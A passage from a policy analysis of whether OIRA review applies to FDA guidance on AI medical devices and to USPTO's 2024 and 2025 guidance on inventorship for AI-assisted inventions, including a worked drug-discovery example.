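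OIRA's lists of pending reviews show what kinds of FDA guidance it reviews, but not whether it reviewed the guidance on planned changes in earlier years. On September 8, 2026, it was reviewing five FDA documents, on cannabidiol products, cadmium in baby food, new dietary ingredients, records for tracing food, and claims that seafood comes from the United States. None was about AI. OIRA marked all five as not economically significant, so they presumably qualified for review under one of the other tests.

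Other lists from 2026 include more medical subjects. In May, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) was reviewing guidance on clinical trials of psychedelic-type drugs and on tests for generic drugs. By late October, *Executive Order Review Search Results* on reginfo.gov included guidance on gene therapies and on checking diagnostic devices during health emergencies. OIRA evidently reviews technical FDA guidance, including some on devices. No FDA title on any of these lists mentions AI, possibly because FDA had not yet finalized its main AI device draft.

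### FDA's own rules and what OIRA would add

FDA has had its own regulation on guidance, 21 CFR 10.115, since 2000. For important documents, such as a first interpretation of a statute or advice on a complex scientific issue, FDA must normally publish a draft and invite comments before putting the guidance into effect. It can put minor guidance into effect immediately and take comments afterwards. Senior officials must approve all guidance, and the public may comment on any document at any time. FDA must also publish a yearly list of topics it may cover, but in practice its centers publish separate lists. AgencyIQ's *The 176 guidance documents that FDA is currently working on* shows roughly how long these lists are in total.

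The regulation also requires FDA to make clear that guidance is not binding. The PCCP document explains that "should" means a recommendation and that companies may use another approach. Advisers to industry sometimes describe guidance in stronger terms. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, write that the August version details what a plan "must include". NSF, a firm that advises manufacturers, writes in *FDA's Roadmap for Guidance Documents 2026* that "New guidance documents always mean new requirements". This fits Parrillo's finding that companies that need an agency's approval tend to do what it seems to want. A device maker does have one real alternative, which is to skip the plan and file a submission for each significant change.

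FDA already provides much of what the 2019 order required, including public comment and senior approval. OIRA review would add scrutiny from outside the agency. Reviewers could question whether the paperwork is worth the effort, and FDA might have to estimate costs that its notices do not discuss. Reviewers would probably have welcomed the references to President Biden's AI policies in late 2024 and asked FDA to remove them in 2025.

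Companies would also get a chance to make their case to White House officials. After FDA sent its cannabidiol policy to OIRA on March 13, 2026, the White House scheduled three meetings with industry executives, according to Business of Cannabis. The policy was still under review in late October, more than seven months after OIRA received it. A similar delay would be a serious drawback for guidance meant to help companies update their software faster.

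### FDA's other AI guidance

McDermott's *FDA Reveals AI Development Cheat Sheet via Draft Guidances* (2025) describes two more AI draft guidances that FDA released in January 2025. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers the whole life of an AI device, from design to use, and the evidence companies should submit. The other draft concerns AI that companies use to produce evidence for FDA's decisions on drugs and biological products.

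The device draft was on FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The Federal Register's record of the draft has no regulation identifier number, and its significance field is empty, which does not show that anyone decided the draft was not significant. If OIRA finds the final version significant, the ten-for-one order could matter more than it did for PCCPs, because the document recommends extra documentation without offering a comparable exemption from later submissions. FDA does not appear to have published a final version of the drug draft.

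FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI devices in fiscal 2027. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. As of June, it did not appear to have authorized any. Generative AI devices can produce false information and behave differently from one setting to another, and some people want FDA to regulate them more like health care providers than like devices. Guidance that took up that proposal would be easier to classify as novel than the PCCP guidance, which had a statutory basis from the start.

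## Patent Office guidance on inventions made with AI

Since 2024, the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), part of the Department of Commerce, has given two different answers to the question of what a person must contribute to an invention made with AI. USPTO had no law on this question to work from, only a court decision that left it open, whereas FDA wrote its guidance on planned changes just after Congress had passed a law on that subject. The case for White House review is stronger for USPTO's guidance than for FDA's, at least for the 2024 version, but neither of USPTO's notices mentions a review.

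### The question the courts left open

Stephen Thaler filed two patent applications that named DABUS, an AI system he developed, as the only inventor. USPTO refused them in April 2020. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in a statute normally means a human being, and the judges found no sign that Congress meant anything else. They said they were not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

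Under older decisions, an inventor is the person who conceives the invention, which means forming a "definite and permanent idea" of the whole thing as it will work in practice. Having a goal or a research plan is not enough, and neither is carrying out someone else's idea. If an engineer works out a new valve in full and a workshop builds it, only the engineer is an inventor. These decisions do not settle whether the engineer is still the inventor if the design came from an AI system.

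A patent contains numbered claims, each describing something the owner can stop others from making or using. Each claim needs at least one human inventor.

### The 2024 guidance

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required USPTO to publish guidance on inventorship for examiners and applicants within 120 days. The agency published *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) on February 13, two weeks before the deadline. It had asked for public input in 2023, receiving 69 written comments and hearing 32 speakers at two listening sessions, but it did not publish a draft of the guidance. The guidance took effect immediately for all applications and patents, regardless of their date, and the public had until May 13 to comment.

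USPTO took its test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 Federal Circuit decision on when one of several people counts as a joint inventor. Under the "Pannu factors", each person must:

1. contribute in some significant way to the conception of the invention or its reduction to practice (making it work);
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the full invention;
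3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

Someone who fails any of the test's three parts is not an inventor. USPTO extended the test to a person working alone with an AI system and required that person to make a significant contribution to every claim.

The agency added principles for applying the test. A person who only gave an AI system a problem would not normally be an inventor, but someone who wrote a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. Recognizing a good output would not necessarily be enough, though improving it could be, and a successful experiment with it could be enough in some cases. People who designed or trained a system to solve a specific problem might also qualify, but not those who merely owned or oversaw one.

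Examiners would generally presume that an application named the right inventors. They were to reject a claim if the evidence showed that no human had contributed significantly to it. Applicants had to disclose evidence that an AI system had made a contribution credited to a person, though USPTO expected this to come up rarely.

### The 2025 revision

In November 2025, under a new director, John Squires, USPTO withdrew its previous guidance in full. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) is two pages long in the Federal Register, compared with nine for its predecessor. It treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and applies the same standard to every invention whether or not anyone used AI.

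When one person uses AI to develop an invention, USPTO now asks only whether that person conceived it. The person must have known every element of the claim clearly enough that making the invention would take only ordinary skill. The Pannu factors, which test for joint inventorship, apply only when more than one human is involved, because USPTO reasoned that an AI system is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor.

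Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the revision to a change of administration, since both versions rest on the same court decisions. They expect examiners to read those decisions more flexibly and grant more patents. *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (Garg and Chagoya Cortés, 2026) calls the revision a "significant policy shift".

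The new test is formally stricter for a lone inventor, who must have conceived the whole invention and not just contributed significantly to it. It may still be easier to meet in practice, because inventors have always been free to use ideas from books and colleagues, and USPTO now treats ideas from AI the same way. That depends largely on whether a person who adopts an AI's idea has conceived it, which the 2025 notice does not settle.

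### A chemist who picks a compound

Suppose a chemist wants a prostate cancer drug that binds to a mutated protein but not to the normal protein. She prompts a generative model for new molecules, picks one of the 50 it produces, makes it in the laboratory and finds that it works. She then applies for a patent on the molecule.

Under the 2024 guidance, her position was doubtful because setting the goal and recognizing a promising output were not enough on their own. She could have pointed to a carefully constructed prompt, or argued that in an unpredictable field like chemistry, nobody could have conceived the drug until the experiment succeeded.

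Her position would have been much better if the molecule had also bound to the normal protein and she had redesigned it. USPTO's *Example 2*, issued with the 2024 guidance, describes a similar case. A model scores about 20,000 known compounds, and a professor chooses the best six for testing. She and a postdoctoral researcher find that the top candidate binds to both forms of the protein, so they change the compound's structure. USPTO counted both researchers as inventors of the new compound. It did not count the colleague who ran the model, because he used only ordinary skill. Nor did it count the data scientist who had trained the model for general use.

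In another version of the example, the professor and the colleague build a generative model for this particular problem, and the model produces the successful molecule. The USPTO counted both as inventors because the molecule would not have existed without the model they designed.

Under the 2025 guidance, a chemist who redesigns a molecule suggested by an AI model should still qualify as an inventor, as long as she had the final structure clearly in mind. If she picks the molecule unchanged, she can argue that she knew its exact structure and use and could make it by ordinary methods, and that the model was only a tool. A competitor can reply that she had only a goal until the model produced the molecule. Examiners still presume that the named inventor is correct, so she would probably get her patent and face the argument later, in court.

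The two model builders' status as inventors is less clear. The Pannu factors still apply between them because they are both human, but the USPTO has withdrawn its principle that building a system for a specific problem can make someone an inventor. They would have to rely on the court decisions behind that principle.

### Developments in 2026

The 2025 version appears to be current. The USPTO's AI page listed no later inventorship notice in April 2026, and 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from November, treats it as still in effect. The report describes an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, which notes that the guidance does not bind courts and that judges have not yet ruled on its approach. Citing *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, the firm also warns that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent, including the claims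 that people invented.

Drug companies have the most to lose. Sterne Kessler's *When AI drives discovery* (2026) describes a hypothetical generic manufacturer challenging the main patent on an approved drug because no human invented the compound. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* finds the new guidance straightforward for a single inventor but criticizes it for ignoring differences between AI models. In *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, Goldstein and Holman (2026) object to the guidance's premise, arguing that AI already invents molecules, that calling it a laboratory tool is a legal fiction, and that owners should be able to apply for patents without naming an inventor.

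### Are instructions to examiners "guidance"?

USPTO labels both notices "examination guidance", so they might escape review under the definition that OIRA borrows from the 2019 order, which excludes both procedural rules and internal guidance not aimed at outsiders. USPTO could say that it was only telling its own staff how to examine applications, and that any rejection would rest on the Patent Act and the court decisions.

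The argument that the document is procedural is weak. Some passages are procedural, such as those on applications first filed abroad, but the main subject is who can obtain a patent. In its 2024 disclaimer, USPTO described the document as agency policy on how it interprets the Patent Act's inventorship requirements. That description is close to the definition of guidance.

The argument that the guidance was internal is also weak for the 2024 version. President Biden had asked for guidance to examiners and applicants, and the USPTO's *AI and inventorship guidance* (2024) announced instructions to "examiners and stakeholders". It also included advice for patent lawyers on what they might need to ask their clients about AI.

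For the 2025 version, USPTO would also have to address Clark's March 2025 memorandum, under which staff instructions can count as guidance if they materially affect dealings with outsiders. An instruction on when to reject a patent claim plainly has that effect. USPTO also used the 2025 notice to tell applicants whom to name when a foreign application lists an AI system as an inventor. Both notices therefore probably count as guidance, and the remaining question is whether they are significant.

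### Applying the four tests

Novelty is the strongest ground for treating the 2024 version of the guidance as significant. The Federal Circuit had expressly left open whether inventions people make with AI assistance can be patented, and USPTO answered by applying a test for human collaborators to one person and a machine. President Biden had also made the subject a priority, and his order referred to "novel intellectual property (IP) questions". The courts had not applied the test to a person working with AI, though USPTO could argue that it was only applying settled case law.

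The 2025 version is a closer case, and OIRA could reasonably have called it significant. USPTO wrote in its announcement, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), that it was creating no new or modified standard, which is an argument against novelty. But it also presented the revision as carrying out Executive Order 14179, President Trump's January 2025 order on AI, so the document concerns a presidential priority. The revision also reverses a policy less than two years old on a point that no court has decided, and Clark's memorandum covers changes to existing guidance.

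The economic test is harder to apply. A patent on a successful drug can protect sales of far more than $100 million a year, but only patents that examiners grant or refuse because of the guidance would count, and neither notice includes an estimate of how many. The threshold for the 2024 version was still $200 million.

The other two tests probably do not apply. No other agency grants patents, so a serious conflict is unlikely. The budget test covers grants of money and user fees, not grants of patents, and neither notice changes a fee.

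If the 2025 guidance is significant, the ten-for-one order applies to it only if the guidance has net costs. It probably has few, since it requires no new paperwork and drops the 2024 advice on disclosure. The savings may also be small, because the duty to disclose remains.

### What the notices and the review log show

Neither Federal Register notice mentions OIRA, Executive Order 12866 or a significance determination. Both have a USPTO docket number but no regulation identifier number. OIRA's *Regulatory Review Disclosure* says that lists of reviews going back to 1981 are available, so a review of either document should be on reginfo.gov, but there appears to be no such entry. As with FDA's guidance, OIRA may have found the notices not significant, or USPTO may never have asked OIRA whether they were.

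A dispute from October 2025 suggests how a USPTO document might avoid review. The agency had proposed a binding rule to restrict challenges to existing patents. Landau (2025), in *Capable of Repetition, But Avoiding Review*, found no record of the proposal on OIRA's website. He had heard secondhand that USPTO told OIRA the rule was not significant, a claim he called "flatly untrue". He guessed that the agency wanted to avoid the opposition that two earlier attempts had met during review. Landau is patent counsel for a technology industry association and opposes the rule. If USPTO could propose a contested rule without review, it could plausibly issue a two-page guidance notice without review too.

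### The Commerce Department's forgotten rule

When USPTO issued the 2024 guidance, the Commerce Department still had a regulation on how to issue guidance. The department's *Promoting the Rule of Law Through Improved Agency Guidance Documents* (2020) added the regulation as part 29 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations to carry out President Trump's 2019 order. It took effect in October 2020.

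The rule covered USPTO. It applied to the department's "component bureaus and agencies" and listed a USPTO web address for petitions to change or withdraw guidance. The department also gave USPTO's guide to trials before its appeal board as an example of a guidance document, which further weakens the argument that procedural advice falls outside the definition.

When President Biden revoked the 2019 order in 2021, he told agencies to rescind the rules that carried it out. The Commerce Department took almost four years to do so. Its *Promoting the Rule of Law Through Improved Agency Guidance Documents Rescission* (2024) removed the department's rule, part 29, on December 18, 2024, because the rule denied the department "necessary flexibility". The rule had therefore not yet been repealed in February 2024.

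USPTO met some of the rule's requirements. The guidance included a disclaimer that it lacked the force of law, and Director Kathi Vidal, a presidential appointee, signed it. But the rule also required the same extra steps for significant guidance as the 2019 order, including OIRA review and a comment period before the final version. USPTO took comments only after issuing the guidance and did not claim good cause for doing so.

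USPTO may still have complied with the rule, because the extra steps applied only to guidance that OIRA had deemed significant, and there is no sign that OIRA had done so for this guidance. An agency that did not ask OIRA for a determination might never trigger those steps, and the department had said only that it planned to seek determinations "when appropriate".

### Replacing guidance without a rulemaking

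The Commerce Department had repealed part 29 by November 2025, when USPTO replaced the 2024 guidance without a draft or a comment period. The notice does not discuss the comments USPTO had collected in 2024 or repeat the disclaimer that part 29 would have required. The Administrative Procedure Act did not require a comment period, because its exemption for interpretative rules and policy statements applies to changing them as well as issuing them. When the Commerce Department repealed part 29, it noted that OMB would still review the department's significant guidance.

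Applicants who relied on the 2024 guidance have little protection. USPTO had warned them that the guidance created no enforceable rights and that the agency might revise it, and the new notice has no transition terms. An applicant who worked alone and documented a "significant contribution" in 2024 may now need to show that she conceived the entire invention. Another may have dropped a claim because the 2024 guidance required it, and the notice does not say whether USPTO would now view that claim differently.

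The change matters less for patents already granted, because courts will apply the statute and their own precedents and are not bound by either version of the guidance. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance* expects future cases to depend partly on what inventors can prove they had in mind at the time. It advises inventors to keep detailed records of how they trained their systems, what prompts they used and how they analyzed or changed the results.
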